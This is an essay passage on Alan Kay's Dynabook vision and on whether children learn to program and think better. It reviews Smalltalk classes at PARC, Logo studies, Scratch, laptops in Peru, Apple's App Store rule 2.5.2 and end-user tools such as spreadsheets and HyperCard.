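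Kay later built this comparison into his teaching. By 1990 he had been working for about four years with the Open School in Los Angeles, which had torn up part of its playground to make room for animals and plants. The children watched the animals, built computer models of them and checked whether the models behaved the same way.

It is harder to see why debugging a spaceship program should make a child better at correcting her opinion of a classmate, or later of a tax proposal. Piaget's theory, which made programs seem natural for children, gives a reason to doubt that it would. If children keep many separate models that need not agree, repairing one may leave the others unchanged. Bruner's child gave two incompatible answers about the same glass of water within moments. Kay's 1989 essay even mentions research in which practice on one kind of problem made people worse at another. After five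 analytical problems in a row, they could be stuck for hours on one that was trivial to solve by picturing it.

The best reply is that the child acquires a habit, and that habits spread more easily than facts if the child has regular reasons to use them. Papert said that French is easiest to learn in France, and wanted a "MathLand" where children would pick up mathematics the same way. Researchers later tested this with LOGO. In 1972, Kay treated the evidence more casually. He noted ample evidence that children are tremendously capable and an equal amount that they are "really quite stupid" and need endless repetition. Since people tend to do better when someone takes an interest in them, he advised adults to be as optimistic as possible. That may be good advice for teachers, but it makes success harder to interpret, because children might do just as well with an enthusiastic teacher and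 no computer.

By 2013 Kay had given up part of the claim. He wrote that his community's naive reliance on "automatic rationalism", the hope that learning about science and systems would make people rational, "doesn't hold up". He now wanted to train people to think well under stress, including pressure from time, other people's opinions and desires they barely notice. This is a considerable retreat, because no programming language provides that training.

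### Can people be literate without writing code?

Kay's definition of literacy requires people to make processes, but they don't have to do it by typing code. Sketchpad's users built working models of bridges with a light pen. Users of VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, wrote formulas in a grid, and Kay called it one of the best ideas anyone had ever had on such a machine. He also admired Martin Luther for shaping a German that could express the Bible, so that Germans didn't all have to learn Latin. By the same reasoning, a better language for computing might look nothing like the programming languages of its day.

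Using finished programs would still not be enough. Kay had a film of a 22-month-old girl who confidently started programs on a Macintosh and saved her work. He called her about 70 percent literate in the "access" part of its interface, although she could not write programs herself.

In the 1972 story, Beth's father speaks comments into his Dynabook for a secretary to type, and he is still their author because he chose the words. If he had only told the secretary to write something polite to the other company, the reasoning in the letter would have been the secretary's. A similar test could apply to programs. Whatever people type or say, a program would be theirs if they can state the rule they have made, predict roughly what it will do, and change it when they turn out to be wrong. Beth passes this test, although her physics is mistaken.

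Programming may also be more like medicine than like writing. In 1999 Kay complained that anyone who had written a few lines of code could claim to be a programmer, and that no body like the American Medical Association certified programmers. He said that being able to pound a nail into a board doesn't make someone an architect. This is compatible with his hopes for children, since most people who can write never publish a book, and he wanted computers to be good for grocery lists as well as sonnets. On this view, specialists would still be needed for large and dangerous systems even if everyone learned to program.

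The history of print supports his political hopes less than he sometimes suggested. In 1990 he said that 80 percent of Europeans could read within about 150 years of 1400. That figure is far too high, and in a later talk he said that general literacy took many centuries to establish. He also admitted in 1990 that only a small part of the population had ever taken up the ideas in books, and that the same would very likely happen with computers. He asked his interviewer to imagine a state that put a piano in every classroom and gave the existing teachers a two-week course. The children wouldn't learn music, he said, because "the music isn't in the piano".

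### Machine teachers and software agents

If the computer can't supply the music, children still need a teacher, and at the start of his 1972 paper Kay considered whether a machine could be one. The best teachers, he wrote, have a good model of themselves, of what they want to communicate and of what the child currently thinks. Others mean well but lack talent, and still others treat teaching as just a job or resent the children. Technologists believed that a teaching machine would at least replace the worst, but Kay thought they would deliver a box that was itself "well intentioned but lacking talent". He asked whether technology could ever produce the best kind of teacher and answered "Maybe", provided that technologists first decided this goal was necessary and desirable.

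The model of the child is the most difficult requirement in his description. A machine can mark an answer wrong without any information about why the child gave it. Mr. Jacobson could send Beth and Jimmy to the library with only a hint because he understood how far they had already come on their own.

In the 1980s, people at Apple went from talking about machines that teach to talking about machines that run errands. Steve Jobs predicted in a 1984 interview that computers would become "agents", like "a little friend inside that box" (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, 2025). In 1987 Apple presented a short film, *Knowledge Navigator*, at a conference on higher education. In the film, a professor comes home and opens a tablet the size of a large book, and a butler in a bow tie appears on the screen and tells him who has called. The professor asks for data on deforestation in the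 Amazon for a talk. A colleague then calls, and they build a simulation together. The people the filmmakers consulted included Kay, who was then meeting weekly with Apple's chief executive, John Sculley.

The film's butler is mainly an assistant. The computer in a 1988 sequel is closer to the teacher Kay had in mind. It helps a man learn to read by prompting him when he pauses while reading a newspaper aloud. Critics found the butler unrealistic even for the distant future, but language models can now do much of what he did.

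Kay's 1989 essay predicted that people would work with agents that acted "as guide, as coach, and as amanuensis" (someone who takes dictation). A year later he explained how an agent differs from a tool. People watch a tool as they manipulate it. An agent takes on a person's goals and acts while the person is away, so it has to watch the person, and the person manages it. For most of history, agents were other people. Kay expected everyone to have perhaps 10 or 20 software agents, because nobody could search a worldwide network by hand. These agents didn't have to be very intelligent. One built about ten years earlier collected news for its owner overnight, and the front page it produced might announce that a meeting was canceled.

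None of the jobs Kay described in that interview involved teaching a child or writing her program. At the Open School, children aged 8 to 10 were using a system called Playground to program animals' behavior with techniques from artificial intelligence. Kay's answer to Papert's question was therefore still the same in 1990. He expected people to manage agents but also wanted children to build them. A child who programs a fish has to work out how it decides where to swim, whereas someone asking an agent for news needs to know what she wants to read.

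First-hand statements by Kay about language models are hard to find. Imitations are easier to find, but they are not evidence of his opinions. Segal's *Alan Kay*, for example, is a book-length discussion of AI that a language model wrote in Kay's style, with a notice that Kay neither wrote nor endorsed it.

Kay wrote about powerful technology in general in a letter of July 18, 2025, the Steve Jobs Archive's *I was asked, “What advice would you give a young creator?”* The letter doesn't mention AI. He wanted technology to be "safe enough", meaning that people and machines together should be stable enough to make progress while staying adventurous. He wanted people to ask "Should we?" and "How should we?" as well as "Can we?", much as he had asked the builders of teaching machines to settle on a goal first. He also repeated that a democracy needs citizens who can deal with the issues instead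 of treating every dispute as a contest of identity. Looking back over 70 years, he thought that people who create something new have a duty to help society understand its implications. He had put a fair amount of effort into explaining his own work to schools and companies, and wrote that he should have put in at least ten times as much.

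## What did children do and learn with the systems that were built?

Some children built painting tools, games and simulations in Smalltalk, and many more have since made programs in simpler systems. It is less certain how many of them learned to program well, or whether programming improved their thinking about anything else. A child who finished a painting tool may have had help, so to find out whether she learned to program, a researcher has to ask her to change the tool or design another one on her own. To find out whether programming also made her better at planning or mathematics, the researcher has to compare her with similar children who did not program.

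### A box called Joe

Kay's group was ready to work with children in the summer of 1973, but nobody in it knew how to teach them. Kay recruited Adele Goldberg and Steve Weyer, who had experience teaching children at Stanford. Goldberg began by imitating LOGO's turtle drawings, but the children made pictures and didn't seem to learn much else. Kay wanted them to make tools that they and other people could use.

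Goldberg then wrote a booklet about squares. *Teaching Smalltalk* (Goldberg and Kay, 1977) explains that a child typed `box new name "joe"` to put a square called Joe on the screen, and `joe grow 50` to enlarge it. Next she opened the definition of a box and changed it, perhaps to draw a spaceship instead of a square. To make Joe move, she had to learn the screen's coordinates.

The booklet explained variables as roles in a movie. In one script, a character called "wheel" turned 10 degrees 36 times, and the child chose which box would play it. Any object could play a role if it could respond to the messages in the script, so a child who had invented a flower or a rocket could use it in her old movies.

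The first class, in the spring of 1974, had four 12-year-olds, and over the next three years children aged 9 to 15 used the booklet. Kathy, who was nine, defined several shapes and assembled a clown from them. Two 11-year-olds, Elliot and Sandy, wrote a version of the video game Pong. When they compared it with the one in stores, they noticed that the path of the store game's ball depended on where it hit the paddle and whether the paddle was moving, and they revised their own game to match. Kay had hoped children would learn this way, by checking a model against the thing it imitates and repairing it.

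A 12-year-old girl who had never programmed decided she should be able to draw with the mouse. According to Kay and Goldberg, she built a painting program without having seen the group's. She later taught Smalltalk to seventh-graders from her school, and one of her pupils made a more elaborate system for building pictures out of polygons. One 15-year-old wrote a program for laying out electronic circuits, and another wrote one that turned music played on a keyboard into a written score.

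Their 1977 article also shows short animations by young children, including a galloping horse and a frog catching a fly. It describes how a child could draw a tune by hand, then copy it and shift its pitch to make a second part. But professional animators had designed the animation system, and musicians had designed the music system. A child could make a good film with the animation system and learn a lot about movement without writing any code.

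### Five months at Jordan Middle School

In the spring of 1976, the group put two of its computers, and later a third, in the independent study center of Jordan Middle School in Palo Alto. Almost 100 children used them over five months, and 53 took a course. More than 400 others saw demonstrations when they visited with their math classes.

| Course | Pupils | Average hours at the center | Range |
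|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 19, falling to 10 in the second part | 45.9 | 14 to 150 |
| Graphics | 15 | 13 | 0 to 60 |
| Geometry | 9 | 12.5 | 4 to 22 |
| Animation | 19, including 9 from other courses | 8 | 4 to 30 |

These hours are minimums, because they come from a log that the children often forgot to sign.

The simulation pupils did the most difficult work. They programmed races between cars, horses and swimmers, and designed their own kind of waiting line, which objects could join, leave or push into. One pupil built part of an amusement park in which people stood in line for rides. All of these pupils had already programmed in BASIC, and they spent more than three times as long at the study center as the graphics class. Most had probably also been identified as gifted, since California paid for the center through a program for "mentally gifted minors", although tutors helped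 other curious children before and after school. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much each of these factors contributed.

Goldberg and Kay asked who had really thought of the ideas and written the code. At first they saved every keystroke, but these records left out what the tutors had said. They then recorded about 50 hours of video and found that adults interfered far more than they had realized, usually to encourage a child. At Jordan there was often no tutor in the room, so the children had to solve more problems themselves.

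Children also solved problems by copying. Goldberg found the same programs on several pupils' disks. One pupil had a copy of another's Spacewar with a maze added and rockets that bounced off its walls. Sometimes a graphics pupil supplied the ideas and a friend who could program wrote the code. Children learned from one another this way, but they could not necessarily have written the programs on their own disks.

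Goldberg tested the simulation pupils by having each one demonstrate a project on video while the person behind the camera kept asking for changes, supposedly to improve the recording. A pupil might have to put trucks in a line of cars or replace a racing car with a swimmer. To make these changes, the pupil had to know which object held which information and where to edit it.

All the pupils could change the pictures and add new abilities to their objects. They were weakest on loops that use the current repetition number in a calculation. One pupil could not turn a race between ten cars into a race between five, because this required changing the spacing as well as the number of repetitions, and the pupil could not work out the new spacing. If ten cars stand 40 units apart, for example, five cars need to stand 90 units apart to fill the same space. Goldberg blamed the course, which had assumed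 that the pupils understood loops from BASIC.

This test is the best evidence from PARC that children learned to program. It covered one small, experienced group, and Goldberg did not test whether the pupils had improved at anything else. The younger children probably made less progress. Goldberg and Kay thought that the programming concept of a class suited children over 11 better, and they wanted to give younger children a picture-based language first.

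### Seventeen ideas in a card file

Kay saw the difficulty more clearly when he taught Smalltalk to 20 adults at PARC who were not programmers. At first they learned faster than the children. Then one of them suggested a small database like a card file, and none of them came close to writing it. Kay wrote it that night and showed them how the next day, but they still couldn't do it on their own. He counted 17 ideas in his program that a beginner would not find obvious. He compared some of them to the arch in architecture, which is hard to discover for anyone who has never seen one.

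The adults knew the language well enough but lacked a stock of designs. Goldberg responded with planning forms on which pupils first listed the objects in a problem and the messages each would receive. They then described each response in English before writing any code. On a form for the box, for instance, the message "grow" would have the note "erase the box, change its size, draw it again". The forms helped a lot, but Goldberg thought it was hard to claim success when only some children succeeded, and only after the greatest effort by them and their teachers.

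By the early 1990s Kay had become more critical of the early results. The children came from Palo Alto schools, which were far from average, and he admitted that his group had been more excited about the successes than the difficulties. He thought roughly 5 percent of people take to any given pursuit naturally, while roughly 80 percent can learn it in time but don't find it natural at all. He never published a count of how many of the PARC children could design a program alone.

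Kay concluded that most people would need several years to learn to program, as they do to learn to write well. He had seen third-graders learn more than 50 features of a new system in a few days. They could answer any question that required one of its tools, but found questions that required two extremely difficult. They happily tried one change after another to see what would happen, but could not work out a sequence of changes to reach a goal.

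Kay also saw no sign that programming had improved the general ability to think of the hundreds of programmers he had met in 30 years. That was only his impression, but by then psychologists had tested the same question with children.

### Planning chores in Manhattan

Logo spread much further among children than Smalltalk did. The company that marketed it estimated that 200,000 to 250,000 children were using it in schools and homes, according to a 1980s press report reprinted in The Daily Papert as *Debate Grows on LOGO’s Effect on Thinking Skills*. Many schools taught programming because they expected it to improve thinking in general.

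In *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills*, Pea and Kurland (1984) tested part of this expectation at a private school in Manhattan. They chose planning because programmers have to break a job into parts and put the parts in order. In their first study they tested 32 children, half of them aged 8 or 9 and half 11 or 12. Half of each age group had Logo in their classroom and spent about 30 hours programming over the year.

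Each child looked at a map of a classroom and planned the shortest route for doing six chores, such as washing the tables and pushing in the chairs. Doing the chores one after another wastes a lot of walking. A better planner breaks them into smaller acts and regroups these by place, so that she washes a table and pushes in its chairs on the same visit. Pea and Kurland scored each plan by the length of its route:

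score = 100 − 100 × (length of route − shortest length) ÷ shortest length

A route 20 percent longer than necessary therefore scores 80. The children could revise their plans as often as they liked, and these were the average scores for their last ones:

| Group | Early in the year | Four months later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, Logo | 70.1 | 86.4 | 16.3 |
| Younger, no Logo | 46.8 | 67.4 | 20.6 |
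| Older, Logo | 96.2 | 107.3 | 11.1 |
| Older, no Logo | 80.5 | 100.0 | 19.5 |

Scores could exceed 100 because of a correction for forgotten chores. The Logo groups scored higher both times, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the children without Logo gained slightly more. The comparison is imperfect because Pea and Kurland had picked Logo pupils who spent a lot of time at the computer and talked readily about their work. Those pupils had also been using Logo for about two months before the first test, and the older ones had little room to improve.

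A year later, Pea and Kurland ran a larger study with a task that looked more like programming. They tested 64 children, half of whom had learned Logo. Each child gave step-by-step commands to an imaginary one-armed robot and made three plans for cleaning a classroom. Half the children could then watch the robot's path on a screen and keep a printout of their commands.

Pea and Kurland expected the programmers to make faster plans, check their work more often, think longer at the start and improve an old plan instead of starting again. They found none of these differences. The robot would have needed an average of about 1,162 seconds to carry out the programmers' third plans and 1,135 to carry out the other children's, when the best possible time was 900. Hardly any of the children asked to see their list of commands, although a message on the screen always offered it.

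Pea and Kurland considered several explanations, including faults in Logo and too little time, but thought the teaching was the most likely one. The teachers had followed Papert's advice to let children discover ideas through their own projects, and had mostly waited for the children to ask questions. Pea later added that the older pupils had more group lessons, along with set assignments on methods such as planning ahead, but that both classrooms still focused on individual projects. In the press report, he recommended that teachers explain how to apply the principles of programming to other activities.

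### Papert's reply

In *Computer Criticism vs. Technocentric Thinking*, Papert (1987) argued that the effect of Logo depends on the teachers and the culture of the classroom, and he objected to treating it like a drug that either works or doesn't. A negative result is hard to interpret when a treatment works only under certain conditions. If patients took a fertility drug in the hospital and had no babies, nobody would conclude that the drug had failed.

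Papert thought it absurd to look for a single effect of Logo in two schools that used it so differently. In a science class in New York, pupils built clocks, some with sand or pendulums and others by writing Logo programs. Pupils who had avoided variables asked about them when they needed one for a clock. At another school, children learned Logo commands in a fixed order and sat with their backs to the teacher, so they had to turn away from their screens to listen.

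He also thought that planning was the wrong thing to measure. Some children plan their programs carefully, but others work by intuition, trying things as they go. He saw Logo as a relief for the intuitive children from the style that school demanded. In an older text reprinted as The Daily Papert's *New Theories for New Learnings* (2026), he denied having claimed that programming improves planning directly. He wrote that fluent programmers could learn in new ways, but only if they and their teachers took the opportunity.

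Papert pointed to a study at Kent State University in which Douglas Clements and Dominic Gullo found that children who used Logo improved more on several tests of thinking than children who used ordinary teaching software. He acknowledged that this study was more likely to find an effect because it tested many skills. Testing many skills also made it more likely to find one by luck.

Papert was right that two studies at one school could not settle what Logo does elsewhere. His argument is weaker as a defense of what schools were doing, because the Manhattan teachers had extensive training and were trying to follow his approach. If Logo didn't help there, in classrooms with a computer for every four children, an ordinary school had little reason to expect it to help. Papert also thought it was hopeless to separate the effects of the computers from those of enthusiastic teachers. But researchers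 can avoid that problem by choosing at random which schools receive the whole package and comparing the schools.

### How much programming is enough?

Children can hardly apply programming to other problems if they haven't learned to program, so Kurland, Pea and colleagues (1986) studied older students with more experience in *A study of the development of programming ability and thinking skills*. They followed 15 students at a large public high school through a second year of programming, and compared them with 13 who had stopped after one year and 16 who had never programmed. An excellent teacher taught the class for 40 minutes a day over 36 weeks, or about 120 hours, four times as long as the Manhattan children had spent on Logo.

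After two years, many of these students still had only a rudimentary understanding of programming, and Kurland and colleagues found no improvement in their reasoning on other tasks. The students had studied six languages in the second year, three of them for only three weeks each, which probably limited what they learned. The more ambitious Logo unit left out turtle graphics, because students can produce attractive patterns without understanding their code, and ended with a simple version of ELIZA, a program that imitates a psychotherapist. Kurland and colleagues wanted researchers to find good ways to teach programming before looking for its effects on anything else.

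The combined results of the many studies done since then are more encouraging. One recent meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research, covered 105 studies and 539 measured effects. On average, people who learned to program scored 0.49 standard deviations higher than comparison groups, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.61. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who learned to program would score higher than about 69 percent of the comparison group. The effect was 0.75 on tasks close to programming and 0.47 on more distant ones. An older meta-analysis of studies with Logo, BASIC and Pascal found a similar effect of 0.41.

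These averages contradict the Manhattan results less than they seem to. A simple comparison would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about a quarter of the time with 16 children in each group, and about half the time with 32. Pea and Kurland could easily have missed a real benefit of average size, especially as they used a stricter test of significance than usual.

The estimated average effect may also be too high. The effect was larger when the comparison group got no special teaching than when it got another kind, so part of the benefit may have come from extra attention. Published studies also reported larger effects than unpublished ones. The gains were greatest in creative thinking, mathematics and awareness of one's own thinking, and smallest in literacy and school achievement.

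*The transfer effects of computational thinking*, a review of teaching that uses ideas from programming to solve problems, also reports benefits in other subjects. It advises teachers to plan lessons with transfer in mind, much as Pea did, and calls for more research outside science and technology. None of these averages shows whether programmers become better at politics or at judging an argument, as Kay hoped they would.

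### Scratch and remixing

Scratch, which Mitchel Resnick's group at the MIT Media Lab released in 2007, brought programming to far more children than Smalltalk or Logo had. Its website has more than 100 million registered accounts. A child builds a program by snapping blocks together, so she can't misspell a command, and she can change the blocks while the program runs. The first versions of Scratch were written in Squeak. Kay's 2013 commentary on the Dynabook appeared in a Japanese book that introduced Scratch to elementary school children.

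Anyone can open a project shared on the Scratch website, look at its blocks and publish a changed copy, called a remix. The pupils at Jordan had done this by passing disks around. Scratch records which project each remix came from, so researchers can study what happens afterward.

Sayamindu Dasgupta and colleagues used these records to compare what young people did before and after remixing. Those who remixed more later used a wider range of blocks than others who had shared a similar number of projects. Young people were also more likely to use a programming concept in their own projects after remixing a project that contained it. This suggests that they learned from other people's code. But the children chose whether to remix, and more curious children may both remix more and learn more.

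Benjamin Mako Hill and Andrés Monroy-Hernández found that the kinds of projects that were remixed most often tended to get less original remixes. A child can change the color of a cat in someone else's game and publish the result without understanding how the game works.

A finished Scratch project is weak evidence of what its maker knows. Efthimia Aivaloglou and Felienne Hermans analyzed about 250,000 projects and found that most were small and few defined procedures, which are named, reusable pieces of code. The children may still have known how to define them, since a simple project such as a birthday card doesn't need procedures. But the finding resembles what Kay saw at PARC, where children enjoyed making things long before they could organize a larger program.

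### Laptops in Peru

One Laptop per Child came closest to giving children something like a Dynabook on a large scale. Kay's friend Nicholas Negroponte presented the project's "$100 laptop" in November 2005 as a computer for schoolchildren around the world. The project drew on the Dynabook, and Kay worked on its educational software, which included Squeak and Etoys.

Peru bought hundreds of thousands of the machines, and the economist Julián Cristia and colleagues evaluated the program by comparing 319 rural primary schools. A lottery decided which schools received laptops first. After about 15 months, the schools with the program had 1.18 computers per pupil and the others had 0.12. The children with laptops used computers much more, both at school and at home. They did no better in mathematics or language, but did slightly better on tests of abstract reasoning, verbal fluency and mental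 speed, by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

The laptops came with programming environments, but usage records showed that the children mostly used standard applications such as the word processor, along with games and music. Programming was a small part of what they did. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether programming improves thinking. It provides better evidence about whether children who own a programmable computer will start programming without much help, which most of these children did not do.

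A follow-up used ten years of records from 531 schools. The laptops had no significant effect on test results, how many pupils finished school or how many went to university. There were some signs that pupils moved up through the grades more slowly. Pupils who had received laptops were better at using computers, but no longer did better on tests of thinking. Their teachers had received some training but were no more skilled with computers than other teachers and seldom used the laptops in class.

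## Why do most computers not let their users change the software?

The companies that turned PARC's research into products sold finished programs because their customers wanted to get a job done. Later, companies gained control over which programs a device could run, and moved many programs onto their own computers, where users can't change them. Some of these decisions made software safer and cheaper, while others mainly protected the companies' business.

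Hardware almost like what Kay described did arrive. The iPad, which Apple began selling in April 2010, weighed 1.5 pounds, had a screen of 1,024 × 768 points and cost $499. It beat Kay's targets for weight and price, even before adjusting his $500 for inflation to about $2,600, and its screen came close to his target. Hack Education (2014) also notes the likeness, but argues that the Dynabook was "personal" because its owners would put their own thoughts, work and programming into it. In the month the iPad went on sale, Apple removed an app that ran children's Scratch projects from its store.

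### What the Macintosh left out

When Steve Jobs visited PARC in 1979, he could see windows and menus, an environment for changing programs, and a network that connected the computers. Maxwell (2006), in *Tracing the Dynabook*, a doctoral thesis on the history of Kay's idea, writes that the windows and menus impressed Jobs so much that he ignored the rest. Apple's Macintosh of 1984, which Kay called the first personal computer "good enough to critique", looked a good deal like Smalltalk, but its owners had no way to shape their own tools. They couldn't, for example, open the code that drew a window.

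Maxwell describes this history as a series of "translations", a term he takes from the sociologist Bruno Latour. Each group that takes over an idea adapts it to its own purposes, and later groups accept the result without asking what it replaced.

| Who took up the idea | What they needed | What it became |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's team, preparing Smalltalk-80 for release | A language for any maker's computer | A tool for professionals in banking, shipping and research |
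| Designers of the Xerox Star | A product for typical office workers | A fixed set of office tasks |
| Makers of the first microcomputers | A machine that hobbyists could afford | A device with crude software |
| Software companies | Products that were easy to explain and sell | Separate applications |
| Companies selling Logo to schools | A recognizable product | A lesson in "computer literacy" |

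The change is clearest in the Star, an office computer that Xerox sold in the early 1980s for close to $20,000. Its professional designers drew on several years of experience with Altos inside Xerox, worked out what office staff would want to do, and built the screen around those tasks. Kay had expected each owner to keep deciding how the machine should work, but the Star's designers decided this in advance for a typical user.

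Maxwell shows how the aim narrowed, but it also narrowed for practical reasons. The first Macintosh had only as much memory as the Alto, which had been too little for Smalltalk to run comfortably. Kay's class of adults at PARC had also failed to design a card file, so a company had reason to doubt that office workers would do better. The memory shortage ended within a few years, but the Macintosh still didn't let its owners change the system.

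Kay reportedly hated the early microcomputers and complained that "there was no hint that anyone who had ever designed software was involved". This was a little unfair to their makers. Kay's group published nothing between 1972 and 1977 and few details of Smalltalk until the 1980s, so a hobbyist could hardly have copied it.

### Applications, app stores and servers

Suppose Beth had bought Spacewar as an application instead of writing it. The company that made it would have compiled the source code into machine instructions and sold her only the instructions. She could play the game, and change the sun's gravity if the programmers had included a setting for it. But she couldn't read the rule for gravity, and only an expert with special tools could replace it.

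In *Malleable Software*, Litt, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) argue for software that users can reshape with little effort at the point of use, and describe what people lose without it. One of them worked on a team that planned its projects with index cards on a wall, including special zones around the main grid. When the team moved to a web-based tracker, it found no way to show such a zone and gave up that part of its routine. Doctors who used to skip irrelevant boxes on paper forms now have to fill them in before the software lets them continue. Some applications accept plugins, add-on programs written by other people, but a plugin can change only what the application's makers have opened to it.

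On an iPhone, Apple also controls the usual way of installing applications. Its staff review every app in the App Store, and buyers cannot edit an app's code. Beth could still write her own Spacewar and load it onto her phone for free with Xcode, Apple's programming tool for the Mac. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* recommend this to people who only want to show an app to family and friends. But she would need a second computer, and she would have to write the whole game to change one rule.

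If the game ran on a company's server, Beth wouldn't even have the machine instructions, only the results on her screen. The company could change the rules overnight or shut the game down, and she would have no old copy to go back to. She could alter only what reached her own browser. For example, Litt and colleagues mention a browser extension that adds a checkbox next to each transaction on Bank of America's website, so that customers can mark what they have reviewed. An extension can't change how the bank's own computers handle a payment, which is good in this case because other people depend on the same records.

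### Apple and the Scratch player

The Scratch app that Apple removed from its App Store in April 2010 could play projects but not make them. Raab (2010), in *Re: Talking to Steve Jobs about Scratch*, quotes its developer, John McIntosh, who wrote that Scratch programs run through an interpreter and that Scratch was not on Apple's list of approved interpreted languages. But McIntosh's other apps, also written in Squeak, stayed in the store. Freudenberg (2010), on the same mailing list, wrote that the difference was that the Scratch player downloaded and ran code from the internet, and Apple wanted users to get the behavior its reviewers had tested.

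Gruber (2010) thought Apple wanted to stop any app from becoming a rival store. For instance, an app that played Adobe Flash programs would have let people get software without going through Apple. He thought Scratch was far too rudimentary to be a threat, but asked whether Apple was supposed to ban only "high-quality interpreters". Mitchel Resnick, whose group had made Scratch, told MIT News that there was no technical reason children couldn't create projects on these devices and that "it's just Apple's policies". Leancrew's *Scratch off* (2010) criticized the rule but pointed out that it had been clear since the store opened, and that the Scratch player had always broken it.

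That September, Apple (2010) relaxed its limits on the tools that developers could use. Its early guidelines still rejected apps that "download code in any way or form", so the change didn't help an app for playing Scratch projects. Apple later made an exception for apps "designed to teach, develop, or test executable code", according to iClarified's comparison of the old and new wording.

Under the rule, now numbered 2.5.2, an app may not download, install or run "code which introduces or changes features or functionality of the app". The exception covers only educational apps, in "limited circumstances", and only if users can see and edit all the source code the app provides. A Scratch player that let children open and change every project might therefore qualify today. Hacklines' *Fixing Section 2.5.2* notes that the store carries many apps for writing programs in languages such as Python.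 Apple itself makes two programming apps, Swift Playgrounds and Shortcuts.

But developers cannot rely on the exception. In June 2026 the developer of Kodogram, an app for learning to program, wrote in *Guideline 2.5.2 Rejection for Educational Coding App* (2026) that Apple had rejected the app twice, although users could see and edit all the code before running it. The makers of iSH, an app that runs typed commands and scripts, wrote the Hacklines article. They removed the app's tool for installing software, but an Apple reviewer used iSH to download the tool again and then rejected the app for having it. They want Apple to distinguish code that a developer sends to an app after review from code that the user chooses to run.

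In 2026 Apple applied rule 2.5.2 to apps for "vibe coding", making software by describing it to a language model and accepting the code without reading it. Apple blocked updates to two of these apps, Replit and Vibecode, and on March 26 it removed a third, Anything, which people had used to publish thousands of apps. The makers of Anything had offered to show new programs in a web browser instead of inside the app, according to *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* (2026). Apple said it wasn't singling out vibe coding. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called Apple's reason for the block a lie, according to iClarified's *Replit CEO Says Apple's App Store Block Justification Is a 'Total Lie'* (2026). In May Replit "worked things out with Apple" and released its first update in four months, according to 9to5Mac's *iPhone vibe coding app ships first update in four months*.

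People in the European Union and Japan can install iPhone apps from stores other than the App Store, but Apple applies rule 2.5.2 to those apps too.

### Buttons, spreadsheets and HyperCard

A few systems did let ordinary users change their software little by little. *User-tailorable systems* (MacLean, Carter and colleagues, 1990) states the idea behind them most clearly. MacLean and colleagues built a system called Buttons at EuroPARC, Xerox's laboratory in Cambridge, England. A button was an object on the screen that held a piece of code and ran it when someone pressed it. One button might print two copies of a document on the printer down the hall.

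Early buttons contained only code in the language Lisp, so a person who wanted a different printer had to edit Lisp. According to Dourish's *Buttons and the Tailoring Culture* (2013), later versions stored such details as parameters, separate from the code, so the same person could change the printer's name without editing the code. Users could start by moving a button or changing its label, then move on to editing a parameter, assembling simple controls from a kit, and finally writing Lisp. They could also send buttons by email, so someone who couldn't write one could start with a colleague's.

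MacLean and colleagues charted how much users could change in a program against the skill each change took. In most software, the line stays flat for changes to settings and then rises steeply, because the next step is full programming. They proposed a gentle slope instead, where each small gain in power needs only a small gain in skill.

Spreadsheets have such a slope, and Beth could build her orbit in one. She would put 0.01, the strength of the sun's pull, in cell F1, and fill in two rows:

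| Row | A: horizontal position | B: vertical position | C: horizontal speed | D: vertical speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | =A2+C3 | =B2+D3 | =C2-A2*$F$1 | =D2-B2*$F$1 |

Then she would copy row 3 down another 62 rows. The spreadsheet adjusts each copy to refer to the row above it, but the dollar signs keep the reference to F1 fixed. A chart of columns A and B shows the ellipse. If she changes F1 to 0.02, the spreadsheet recalculates every cell that depends on it, and the ship completes a lap in about 44 steps instead of 63.

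Beth hasn't had to write a loop, the idea that gave Goldberg's pupils the most trouble, because copying the row repeats the calculation. She can also see all the steps at once and look for the row where something goes wrong. It would have been even easier to open someone else's orbit spreadsheet and type a new starting speed. Litt and colleagues point out that everyone who opens a spreadsheet has the full editor, and that its plain look makes people less afraid to change it. But a spreadsheet is poorly suited to the rest of Spacewar, which includes two players, thrust buttons and torpedoes.

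Spreadsheets came from the microcomputer industry, not from PARC. Kay described the spreadsheet in 1984 as "a simulation kit". Spreadsheets are the most successful case of end-user programming, which is programming by people who want the result for their own use and are not professional programmers. Microsoft Excel's source code is closed, yet its users program by writing formulas. A company can evidently keep its own code closed and still sell people something they can program.

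HyperCard, which the Apple programmer Bill Atkinson created, imitated a stack of index cards that could hold text, pictures and buttons. Users chose one of five levels:

| Level | What it added |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reading cards and pressing buttons |
| 2 | Typing and editing text |
| 3 | Drawing and painting |
| 4 | Making buttons and linking cards |
| 5 | Writing scripts in a language called HyperTalk |

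The lower levels protected beginners from breaking things by accident. The higher ones were in the same program, so a curious user had nothing else to buy or install. At level 4, a user who wanted a button to open another card only had to point to that card, and HyperCard wrote the script:

```
on mouseUp
  go to card id 4017
end mouseUp
```

At level 5 the user could open this script, read it and add a line. Unlike Kay's adults, who had to invent a card file, HyperCard's users started with one and altered it. But they had to build everything out of the parts Atkinson had chosen. Kay admired HyperCard, but said that "stack", "card", "field" and "button" set his teeth on edge, because a Smalltalk user could define any kind of object.

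From 1987 Apple installed HyperCard on every new Macintosh, and people exchanged thousands of stacks, as the programs made with it were called. The Open School in Los Angeles allowed no video games on its computers unless the children had made them, so they made and shared their own, mostly in HyperCard. Apple later supplied only a program for viewing stacks, sold the tools for making them separately, and eventually gave HyperCard up. Maxwell thinks the trouble was that nobody could say briefly what HyperCard was for. A drawing program is for drawing, but HyperCard's users had each found their own purpose for it, and because it came with the computer, they had never had to decide whether to pay for it.

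### What professional software does better

Most people have good reasons not to write their own software. If programmers spend 1,000 hours on a feature for a million users, that is 3.6 seconds of work per user, which no amateur can match. Litt and colleagues, who want users to have far more control, still credit mass-produced software with polish, reasonable prices, and progress in reliability, security and accessibility. A large company can pay people to make a program work with a screen reader for blind users, which someone writing a tool for herself is unlikely to do. Support is also easier when everybody has the same version. If a Smalltalk user changed how her windows worked and broke them, someone helping her by telephone would have to guess what she had changed.

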